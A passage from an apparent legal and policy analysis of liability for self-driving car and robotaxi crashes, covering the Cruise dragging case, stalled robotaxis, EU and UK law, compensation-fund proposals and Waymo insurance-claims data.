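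The complaint about cost is only partly convincing. The injuries happen no matter who pays for them, and without the directive, victims, owners and their insurers would bear more of the cost, though none of them can repair the software. But the additional lawsuits and document searches are a real expense, including for manufacturers whose cars turn out to be safe.

A more specific worry is that disclosure could expose trade secrets. In a March 2026 statement published by the Deutscher Bundestag (2026), the chambers of commerce called for fair procedures when courts order disclosure. A carmaker may fear that an expert who studies its software for a victim will later work for a competitor. Courts can respond by limiting who sees the documents, closing hearings or releasing redacted versions. They must also refuse broad requests for anything that might be useful. These protections seem adequate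 for crash logs and test results, which reveal much less than the software itself.

Consumer groups object that victims still have to prove too much. During the negotiations, BEUC, which represents consumer organizations across Europe, wanted the burden of proof to shift to the manufacturer, but the EU decided against this. Even the final presumption requires the victim to show that a defect or causal link is likely, which may require an expert whose fee exceeds the value of a small claim.

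Defenders of the compromise can reply that fully reversing the burden of proof would make manufacturers pay whenever the evidence was inconclusive, even if the software had probably worked correctly. For cars, the consumer groups' objection is strongest in countries where victims cannot simply claim from the owner's insurer.

### Britain's review

Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which it passed to implement the 1985 directive. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity and does not mention software. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of whether the Act suits digital products and artificial intelligence.

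If the crash after the overnight update happened in Liverpool, and the government had recognized the car as self-driving, the car's insurer would pay the pedestrian under the 2018 Act. The insurer would then have a harder time recovering the money from the manufacturer, which could argue that the car had no defect when supplied. The insurer also could not rely on a presumption if the software proved too complex to explain.

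Northern Ireland must implement the new directive by 9 December 2026, even though it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A manufacturer could therefore face the directive's presumptions after a crash in Belfast but not after the same crash in Liverpool.

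## When the stop does the harm, or no one orders it

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped for about a twentieth of a second, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published two investigations, a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators. Quinn Emanuel was working for both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's.

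### The Cruise crash

The pedestrian had entered the crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Exponent reconstructed what happened next.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet from where it will hit her |
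| −0.25 | The robotaxi, travelling at 19.1 mph, starts to steer and brake |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | It detects that its wheels are turning unevenly and begins to stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car responded wrongly because its software misidentified where it had hit her. Just before the impact, its lidars could detect only her raised leg, and the software recorded a collision on the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software classified a side collision as less severe, so the car headed for the edge of the road. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The software treated any unidentified object as a pedestrian, so its failure to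 recognize her as a person did not cause the pullover.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would have found out what had happened before driving on. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the first impact was also avoidable. Exponent's own calculation supports him, because braking as late as 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it. That was 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her in view of the robotaxi's camera, which is too little time for most human drivers to react and stop, but enough for a computer. Under a human-driver standard, Cruise would therefore probably have been liable only for the dragging, and doctors might have struggled to separate those injuries from the earlier ones. A design claim could have covered both the first impact and the dragging.

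#### Why the car should have stayed where it was

Pulling over usually makes a stopped car safer. After a collision with a person, it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and Cruise's software could not reliably check that. The software moved the car anyway, based on a single estimate of where the impact had been. Moving offered almost no benefit, since the car was already in the outermost lane.

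Remote staff connected to the car's cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. In a later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman notes that the dragging would not have happened if the car had waited for their confirmation. A one-minute wait would have blocked one lane of a city street.

Never moving after a collision would be a bad rule too. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. A better design holds the car still at first and quickly has the scene checked by a person who has the authority to order a small movement.

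#### What it cost Cruise

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise played a video of the crash and waited for questions, but poor internet connections disrupted the video in several of them. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. But ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

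California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems. The company said its software update would have kept the car still.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, all for incomplete reporting:

- $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which also placed Cruise under at least two years of extra oversight
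- a $500,000 criminal fine, announced in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*
- $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information

The pedestrian settled for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Fortune (2024), so no court ruled on the design. GM later gave up on robotaxis, after the business had accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses, KQED reports.

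Courts have ruled on few cases in which a driverless car caused harm by stopping. Apart from the named incidents and lawsuits, the claims discussed below are hypothetical and based on general legal rules.

### A driver hits a stalled robotaxi

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right lane, 30 metres past an on-ramp, where there was no shoulder. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV moved out to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain.

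Every road user has a duty not to create unreasonable danger for others, so the people in the pickup could sue both Waymo and the SUV's driver for negligence. They could also bring a design claim against whoever supplied the car or its driving system. Waymo's own crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, would be useful to both sides. According to the report, the car was within its operating limits, which is hard to reconcile with Understanding AI's account of the routing error. But the report also records that the car drove on by itself after the crash, so a lawyer would ask why it could not have done so two minutes earlier.

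Causation is the harder point. The Waymo didn't hit anyone, and four vehicles, two of them buses, had already passed it safely. Waymo could argue that the SUV's driver was the real cause. The pickup's occupants could answer that a car stopped just past an on-ramp forces every merging driver to change lanes immediately, so a crash was foreseeable.

A driver who runs straight into a stalled robotaxi will usually bear part of the blame. Suppose the driver loses $500,000 and a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the driver and 40 per cent on the operator. The driver recovers $200,000 in California but nothing in Florida. In Germany, the robotaxi's owner is liable even without fault, because courts treat a car stopped in traffic as still in operation, but they reduce the award to reflect the driver's share of the blame. The EU directive lets the driver claim from the manufacturer if a defect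 caused the stop, with a similar reduction. A passenger in the driver's car could claim their own losses in full.

A robotaxi's stopping place has already led to a lawsuit. In June 2025, the cyclist Jenifer Hanki sued Waymo and Alphabet after a passenger opened a Waymo's door into her path in a San Francisco bike lane. The complaint, published by Bay Area Bicycle Law (2025), alleges that the car had stopped beside a no-stopping sign. Hanki is seeking damages for battery, emotional distress and negligence, according to Hoodline (2025).

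In many states, breaking a safety rule counts as evidence of negligence, but only if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The sign Hanki describes made an exception for six-wheel commercial vehicles, so Waymo could argue that the sign was meant to reserve the kerb for deliveries, not to protect cyclists. Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask either whether the stop was lawful or whether a taxi would have stopped there. The second question may favour Waymo, since taxis stop in such places all the time.

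### An ambulance arrives late

On 14 August 2023, two stalled Cruise cars delayed an ambulance carrying an injured pedestrian in San Francisco, according to fire department reports described by FireRescue1. The patient died, and emergency workers linked the death to the delay. Cruise replied that the ambulance had a clear path and that another ambulance had used it. The fire department later said its chief had not attributed the death to Cruise. Two emergency physicians told Understanding AI, for its article *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*, that a one-minute delay was unlikely to matter for someone so badly hurt.

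The patient's family could sue the operator, and the developer if the software was at fault. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential older summary of American law, supports a duty here because it makes people liable if they negligently prevent someone from giving necessary aid that they know or have reason to know about. A court would have to decide whether a company "has reason to know" of an ambulance when its car's microphones pick up a siren.

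A human mistake is easier to prove than a software defect. When a Waymo blocked rescuers at the Dallas gas explosion, a remote dispatcher asked for an officer's identification before acting, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). A victim's family could argue that this delay was careless without examining any code.

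Video can establish that a car was in the way, as it did after the Austin shooting, where Waymo and emergency officials confirmed what a bystander had filmed (Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) carries both confirmations). It cannot show what the delay did to the patient. Suppose a delay cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40 to 35 per cent, and the patient dies. Out of 100 such patients, 65 die, and 5 of those would have lived without the delay. The chance that the delay caused this death is:

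5 ÷ 65 ≈ 8 per cent

An American civil court normally requires a probability of more than 50 per cent that the delay caused the death. If a patient who died had an 80 per cent chance of survival before the delay, the delay would have to have reduced that chance below 60 per cent to meet this standard.

Some American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself, mostly in claims against doctors. If a court extended this rule to robotaxis and valued the whole loss at $5 million, it would award $250,000 for a chance reduced by five percentage points. French courts also compensate for lost chances, while German courts generally do not. The EU directive's presumptions would not be enough for the claim to succeed, because the family would still have to show that the delay was a likely cause.

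### A mistaken or forged stop order

Suppose an employee tries to stop one robotaxi but selects 200 by mistake. The robotaxis brake in their lanes on an expressway, much as Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, and the pile-up injures a dozen people. In the United States, the operator is liable for its employee's carelessness, and the record of the order should make the carelessness easy to prove.

The victims could also claim that the design was defective because it let one person stop 200 cars without a second approval, or because the cars stopped without looking for a safe place. A cap on the number of cars per order would cost very little, so the victims could propose it as a strong alternative design. The distinction between an employee's mistake and a defective design matters more in Europe, because the directive does not cover the mistake as such. A claim based on the mistake depends on national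 law, but missing safeguards could make the system itself defective.

If a hacker sent the order, the victims will probably never find the hacker, or will find someone who can't pay. An American company could argue that the crime broke the chain of causation, but courts tend to reject this defence when the company should have guarded against that kind of crime. The victims would still have to show which protections were reasonable and that they would have stopped this attack.

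European victims can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer if the hacker exploited a defect, but their claim against a German owner is less certain. If someone uses a car without the owner's knowledge or consent, that person is liable instead of the owner, unless the owner's fault made the use possible. Lawmakers wrote the rule with car thieves in mind, and a court would have to decide whether a hacker who only stops a car is "using" it.

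Suing over a wrongful order from a police officer or regulator would be even harder in the United States, where public bodies are immune from many claims, especially over decisions that involve judgment. The victims might only be able to sue the company, which could reply that the law required it to obey.

### A company knows of a fault and keeps driving

The day after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record. Quinn Emanuel reports that Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". The cars kept running in San Francisco for three more weeks, until the state suspended the permits.

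Vogt's argument has some merit. Grounding robotaxis sends their passengers back to cars with human drivers, who also hurt people. But the company had options between grounding every car and changing nothing. It could have required a remote employee's approval before any car moved after a collision, which would have removed most of the danger while blocking a few lanes. If a second pedestrian had suffered the same injury during those three weeks, the company's failure to take this easy precaution would have been the strongest part of the negligence claim.

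Waymo faced a similar decision when its cars illegally passed school buses. According to a timeline on the website Humanoid Liability, the Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes by 1 December 2025, two weeks after a first software update that did not fix the fault. Waymo announced a recall four days later. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) also describes the recall and a second federal investigation, into a collision with a child. Waymo could have kept its cars away from bus routes for a few hours each school day until a fix worked.

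The hardest thing to prove is often what the company knew. Cruise's internal messages became public because Cruise partly waived the confidentiality of its lawyers' communications, which a company in a lawsuit would rarely do. In the United States, proof that executives knew of a danger can also bring punitive damages. German courts do not award them, and under the EU directive a victim does not have to prove that the company knew.

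#### Whether a remote stop widens the duty

The current Restatement creates no general duty to recall. To decide whether a seller must warn customers after the sale, it asks whether:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk of harm
- the seller can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk
- a warning can reach them and they can act on it
- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them

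Federal law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA, normally within five working days, notify owners and repair the cars free of charge. Victims cannot sue directly to enforce these duties. Since 2016, large rental companies have also had to stop renting out recalled cars until they are repaired, with 24 or 48 hours to comply. That rule covers cars "rented without a driver", which could describe a robotaxi, although a passenger buys a ride and does not rent the car.

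Being able to stop cars remotely adds little to a robotaxi operator's legal duty, because the operator could always have kept the cars in the depot. It mainly means the operator can no longer excuse a delay by saying that grounding the cars takes time.

The change is greater for cars a manufacturer has sold. If it can switch off automated driving overnight and leave owners to drive by hand, it has a much cheaper option than a traditional recall. A court could reasonably expect it to use that option when a warning would not be enough. Immobilizing the whole car is different, because it could strand a family far from home over a fault that affects only the automated system.

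German courts require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. But in a 2008 case about nursing-care beds, the Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer does not always have to pay for repairs, because a warning may protect people well enough. That reasoning is weaker when the people in danger are pedestrians. EU vehicle-approval law also requires manufacturers to tell the authorities immediately about a serious risk.

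### Losses that the law seldom compensates

In May 2026, a Waymo drove Elliot Slade and his fiancée through cones into a construction zone on Highway 101 and sped up (Johns 2026, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*). Nobody stopped it in time, and police pursued the car until it stopped in a residential area. The company offered the couple $120 in free rides, according to Moneywise's *‘We’re going to die right here in the Waymo’*. American courts are wary of claims for fright without physical injury, although some would allow them from people who were in immediate danger. A brief fright would probably not count as the medically recognized harm that the EU directive requires.

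People stuck behind a stalled car have even less chance of compensation. In March 2026, a Waymo reached the edge of its service area in Miami and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes. If a blockage like that delays 2,000 people by 10 minutes each, they lose 333 hours in total. At $20 an hour, that is about $6,700 altogether but only $3.33 per person.

A shop or delivery firm may lose far more and still have no claim. Courts generally refuse to compensate financial losses unless they follow from the claimant's own injury or property damage, because one accident could otherwise lead to claims without any clear limit. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims on this ground from businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. The EU directive and Germany's rules on car owners' liability also exclude such losses. An American city might sue over repeated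 blockages as a public nuisance, which traditionally includes obstructing a highway, but it would usually seek an order to stop them rather than compensation.

### Whether liability makes cars stop too often

If a company pays for the people its cars hit but not for the traffic they block, it has a reason to make them stop too readily. Suppose a robotaxi sees an object in its path that it can't identify. Driving into a person would cost the company $5 million. Stopping would cost other road users $200 in lost time and the company $10 in lost business. A company that counts only its own costs stops whenever the chance of a person exceeds:

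$10 ÷ $5,000,000 = 1 in 500,000

If it had to pay the $200 instead, it would stop only when the chance that an object was a person exceeded 1 in 25,000. Because it doesn't have to, it stops for objects 20 times less likely to be a person.

Waymo's crash record fits this argument. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and the Waymo was usually not at fault. When the Waymo did seem to have made a mistake, it had almost always been too cautious, stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

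But a pattern of cautious mistakes does not show that liability caused them. The car on US 101 stopped because of a routing error. Software that struggles to interpret a scene would stop often even if nobody could sue. The company can also be liable for stopping, although its share of the liability for a rear-end crash is likely to be small because juries tend to blame the driver behind.

Regulators and the public also put pressure on companies to avoid blockages. In the months before California approved the expansion of paid robotaxi services in 2023, San Francisco officials reported dozens of cases of cars stopping and blocking traffic, according to Fortune (2025). The Cruise car that dragged the pedestrian was following a rule meant to move it out of traffic. Neither investigation established that complaints about blocked streets had influenced that rule, but the crash shows that designers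 can also err by giving too much priority to clearing the road.

The incentive to stop too often is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is probably strongest on quiet streets, where a stopped car causes delay but few crashes. On a freeway, a needless stop can injure people who will sue. Charging companies for every blockage would make them consider the delay to other people. But unless the charge allowed for a pause after a collision, it would also give them a reason to move a car before anyone had checked underneath it.

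## Proposals for who should pay

A rule about who pays for a crash can affect whether the crash happens. Suppose a manufacturer could spend $50 million on a software fix that would prevent 10 crashes, each causing $8 million of harm. The fix would prevent $80 million of harm, a net gain of $30 million for society. But the manufacturer compares the $50 million with the share of the harm it would have to pay for.

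| Share of the harm the manufacturer pays | Saving from the fix | Manufacturer's gain or loss | Does it make the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $80 million | +$30 million | Yes |
| A third | $26.7 million | −$23.3 million | No |
| None | $0 | −$50 million | No |

The manufacturer breaks even on the fix at a share of 62.5 per cent. Tesla's share in *Benavides* was 33 per cent, which would be too low to justify the fix here unless the manufacturer also expected punitive damages of more than $23.3 million. If it owed full compensation but only half the victims sued, it would expect to pay $40 million and would still not make the fix. A recall or the fear of bad publicity might lead it to do so anyway.

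### Manufacturers pay for every injury

In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018), law professors Kenneth Abraham of Virginia and Robert Rabin of Stanford propose making manufacturers pay without proof of a defect. The makers of level 4 and level 5 cars would finance a national fund. Abraham and Rabin model it on workers' compensation, which replaced most American lawsuits over workplace injuries with fixed benefits.

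The fund would compensate passengers, pedestrians and cyclists for injuries that arise from the operation of an automated car. It would pay:

- all medical expenses
- up to $1 million for lost wages
- up to $500,000 for pain and suffering from lasting injuries
- up to $1 million to the heirs of a person who dies

In exchange, victims could no longer sue the manufacturer or its suppliers, except for punitive damages. They could still sue an outsider such as a hacker. The fund would not cover property damage, or injuries that an owner caused by neglecting maintenance or software updates.

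The main argument for the plan is that the manufacturer, not the owner, controls how the car drives. Making manufacturers pay for every injury also gives them a reason to research dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Under current defect law they have less reason to, because a claim over such a danger would probably fail. The fund would probably also spend less on lawyers than the parties to lawsuits do. Abraham and Rabin cite older studies in which legal fees took 45 cents of every dollar spent on car-accident lawsuits, compared with overheads of about 7 cents under a pure no-fault system.

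The caps are the plan's main weakness. The jury in *Benavides* valued the parents' loss at $59 million, but the fund would pay them at most $1 million for a similar death in a driverless car. People could buy extra cover, perhaps up to $10 million, but many would not. Caps also weaken the incentive to improve the software. If benefits averaged $4 million in each of the 10 crashes, the $50 million fix would save the manufacturer only $40 million, so the manufacturer would not make it.

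The fund would also start late, because Abraham and Rabin would wait until a quarter of all registered vehicles were highly automated. In the United States that is about 70 million vehicles, and Waymo has roughly 4,000.

### Manufacturers pay the state

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, thinks that making manufacturers compensate victims would do little to prevent collisions between automated cars. His example in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) is a collision that costs each of two owners $25,000. With no liability, each owner bears $25,000 of the $50,000 total. If each manufacturer has to compensate the owner of the other car, it passes that cost on to its own customers. Each owner then pays for the other's loss but is compensated for their own, so each still bears only half the total.

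Shavell proposes that each manufacturer pay the state for the harm to the other car. Each owner would bear their own losses and also pay their manufacturer's charge, and so would face the full $50,000.

The rule also affects how much people drive. Suppose an owner is considering driving 1,000 extra miles a year, which are worth $60 to them after energy and wear. Those miles cause an average of $100 in crash losses, half to the owner and half to people in other automated cars, so they cost society $40 more than they are worth.

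| Rule | Owner's own losses | Charge for others' losses | Cost to the owner | Does the owner drive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $50 | $0 | $50 | Yes |
| Manufacturers pay victims and add the cost to the car's price | $0 | $0 per extra mile | $0 | Yes |
| Manufacturers pay victims and charge owners by the mile | $0 | $50 | $50 | Yes |
| Manufacturers pay the state and charge owners by the mile | $50 | $50 | $100 | No |

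The same reasoning applies to the software fix. If the 10 crashes were collisions with other companies' automated cars and the losses fell equally on both sides, the manufacturer would pay only $40 million under ordinary strict liability. Under Shavell's rule, it would pay the state $40 million and its own customers would face another $40 million in losses. The combined $80 million would justify the fix, provided that customers recognized the danger and paid more for a safer car.

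Shavell's claim that strict liability is no better than no liability assumes that buyers can judge how safe a car is, which is a serious limitation. If they can't, a manufacturer with no liability has little reason to spend money on safety. The claim also doesn't apply to accidents with pedestrians, who rarely damage the car that hits them. A manufacturer that compensates the pedestrian already bears the whole loss, and Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well in such cases.

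Victims would receive nothing from the manufacturer. Shavell replies that they can insure themselves, which costs less than suing. But Abraham and Rabin point out that Americans are underinsured against long-term disability, so a badly injured cyclist might be left with large losses. Companies and owners would also have a reason to hide crashes, since doing so would save them $50,000 in Shavell's example. He expects the cars' electronic records to prevent this. Because Cruise's reports were incomplete, the state would be wise to collect those records directly.

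### Keeping negligence or owner insurance

Some scholars prefer to adapt existing law. In *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, Epstein (2019) defends traditional legal rules as a way to encourage innovation. Koopman and Widen's "computer driver" rule would keep negligence law and require no new fund.

But its human standard gives manufacturers little reason to make cars safer than a careful human driver. If such a driver would have avoided all 10 crashes, the manufacturer owes $80 million and makes the fix. If no human could have avoided them, it owes nothing under this rule and doesn't make the fix, even though the software could have prevented every crash.

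Another option is to keep owner insurance and let the insurer recover its money from the manufacturer, as Britain and Germany do. This pays victims quickly. Abraham and Rabin object that owners cannot make their cars drive more safely. Higher premiums would influence the manufacturer only if buyers compared insurance quotes before choosing a car and the manufacturer noticed the lost sales.

Recourse gives the manufacturer a more direct incentive, but only if insurers use it successfully. In the example, the manufacturer would make the fix only if insurers recovered more than 62.5 per cent of the $80 million. Rules that help insurers obtain evidence can therefore prevent crashes as well as determine who pays for them.

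### Limiting manufacturers' liability

In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi worry that manufacturers will pay too much. A driverless car can detect more than a human, so after almost any crash a lawyer can argue that the car should have avoided it. Manufacturers could face more claims even as the number of crashes falls. Marchant and Bazzi note that GM settled with the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson even though the police blamed only him in their report.

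Marchant and Bazzi cite a rough estimate that liability could add 5 to 34 per cent to the annual cost of owning an automated car, before any increase in punitive damages. If those costs delayed cars that were safer than human drivers, more people would die in ordinary cars. They would start with agreed safety standards that help juries judge a company's conduct. They also mention a fund like the one Congress created for injuries from childhood vaccines, but consider a ban on all product claims too radical.

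Geistfeld's twice-as-safe rule would limit manufacturers' liability more directly. Abraham and Rabin answer that a chainsaw's guard can be badly designed even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. In the software example, a manufacturer that passed Geistfeld's test would owe nothing on a design claim for the 10 crashes and would have no financial reason to prevent them.

A failed prediction also weakens the case for a liability shield. In 1993, the conventional view was that advanced vehicle controls would be uninsurable unless legislatures limited liability, but carmakers later sold systems such as adaptive cruise control without such limits. Bryant Walker Smith makes this point, according to *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes.

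### Making robotaxi companies always pay

Changing Lanes proposes that states refuse a permit to any company that does not accept all liability for incidents that occur while its system is driving. The company could recover money from its suppliers later, but the victim would deal with only one defendant. The rule would also show regulators, who may not be able to evaluate driving software themselves, whether its developer is confident enough to accept liability for it.

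One objection, which the newsletter attributes to Marchant and Lindor (2012), is that small companies might be unable to get insurance, which would leave the market to the largest ones. Changing Lanes replies that insurers can more easily price a liability that a company accepts in advance than an unpredictable verdict like *Benavides*. The reply is only partly right, because a jury could still decide how much the company owed and add punitive damages.

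The proposal also needs a clearer definition of an incident. If another driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo, Waymo's system is controlling the stationary car, but few people would want Waymo to pay that driver. Accepting liability also proves little about a company that has no money to pay. Changing Lanes says no jurisdiction has formally adopted the rule. Michigan's law on carmakers' ride services comes close, but it applies only when the driving system is at fault.

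Smith and Wansley address the problem of companies and drivers who can't pay. Their 2026 plan for robotaxis focuses on costs that travellers impose on others, such as pollution and congestion, and largely leaves out crash liability. They would charge every form of travel for the costs it imposes. If that is politically impossible, they would charge all motor vehicles, then fleets, then automated vehicles, and only as a last resort robotaxis alone. A charge on robotaxis alone could push passengers back into ordinary cars.

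They would apply the same approach to liability insurance by sharply raising the minimum for all vehicles. South Carolina required $10,000 of cover in 1963, equivalent to about $230,000 today after adjusting for medical inflation, but now requires only $25,000 for one injured person. Some states already require automated-vehicle companies to show that they can pay $5 million. A $230,000 minimum would have covered the Californian cyclist's whole $140,000 loss in the earlier example, if somebody was liable.

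Smith and Wansley acknowledge that making travel more expensive hurts poorer people most, and suggest returning the revenue from taxes and charges to households. That would not work for insurance, because the higher premiums go to insurers, not the government.

### What companies have promised

In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, though it did not yet have such a car to sell. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses that its automated parking system caused in China, so that owners would not have to claim on their own insurance. The promise did not cover driving on the road.

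Mercedes-Benz's pledge is narrower than it first appeared. In 2022 its executives told *Road & Track* that the company would accept legal responsibility for its level 3 system, Drive Pilot. Koopman pointed out the following year that Mercedes had accepted only the liability for product defects that it already had by law, and had not promised to pay whenever the system drove carelessly.

According to Changing Lanes, the American subscription terms for Drive Pilot, which Mercedes updated in March 2024, favour the company further. They limit its liability for negligence and product defects, and require the customer's insurance to pay first. The customer also waives subrogation, the insurer's right to take over a claim and recover its money. The terms send disputes to arbitration and rule out class actions.

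Tesla's manual makes the driver responsible for the car's speed and control even when Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is on. Tesla's purchase agreement requires arbitration and bars class actions. Tesla had not disclosed how it insured its Austin robotaxi service when Changing Lanes examined the terms in spring 2026.

The newsletter reports that Waymo accepts responsibility for its driving system in every city, including Austin and Atlanta, where Uber manages the fleet. Waymo can still argue in a particular case that it was not at fault.

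Companies that share a robotaxi service can divide the final cost through an indemnity, a promise by one company to reimburse another. Suppose a pedestrian wins $2 million from a developer after a crash, and investigators blame worn tyres that a ride-hailing platform should have replaced. If the platform has agreed to indemnify the developer for losses caused by poor maintenance, it repays the $2 million. A similar agreement with the fleet's owner could cover damage to the cars. If the platform goes bankrupt, the pedestrian still keeps the money, but the developer bears the loss.

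These agreements can also affect safety. Abraham and Rabin suggest that a carmaker could require its tyre supplier to pay part of the cost of crashes that blowouts cause. But an indemnity that covered a developer's own software mistakes would give the developer less reason to fix them, because another company would pay for the harm.

### What insurance claims show

The best-known insurance evidence comes from Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. They compared liability claims against Waymo for injuries and property damage with those against human drivers insured in the same areas. Claims data can include crashes that nobody reported to the police, and they reflect what a company might owe better than crash counts do.

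The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo had no injury claims (Waymo, 2023) and 0.78 property claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the human rate relies on possibly inaccurate estimates of how far insured people drove.

The second study extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Human Progress quotes the main figures from Waymo's announcement.

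| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Waymo (2024) reported that it still had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than newer cars (2018–2021 models) with features such as automatic emergency braking.

The estimated reduction in injury claims is large but imprecise. If the human figure is exact, two claims are consistent with a true reduction of about 72 to 99 per cent. Both claims were still open, and victims may take years to file one. The study also counted claims without comparing their cost, so a bruised arm counts the same as an injury like the one Cruise's victim suffered. Few of the traffic jams and delayed ambulances that stalled cars cause would appear in these figures.

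Later Waymo studies cover far more miles, but they count crashes instead of claims, and their data are still hard to apply elsewhere. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) analysed 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. More than 90 per cent of those miles were in three of the areas, and every software update can change the risk.

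Jang calculated how much weight an insurer should give to each city's own record, with the rest going to the average for all the cities. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. For example, if the average is 6 crashes per million miles and one city has had 4, Jang's method gives an estimate of about 5.8 at the lowest weight and 5.1 at the highest. Jang also tested a way of giving more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic, and calculated that its advantage would become detectable only with about 12 cities. Waymo has since passed that number, although its newest cities have little driving history.

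An insurer also can't assume that Waymo's record applies to another company. By mid-March 2026, Tesla had reported 15 crashes over roughly 800,000 paid robotaxi miles, according to Changing Lanes, or about one every 53,000 miles. Jang's data for Waymo show one every 179,000. The two services drove in different places and periods, and 15 crashes is a small sample, but the gap is large enough that an insurer would want Tesla's own data.

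The claims figures suggest that a company with Waymo's record could afford to accept liability for the crashes its software causes, which weakens the case for shielding it. They are less useful for estimating the cost of Abraham and Rabin's fund, because the Swiss Re studies count claims under laws that usually require proof of fault or a defect. The fund would also pay for injuries when nobody could prove either.
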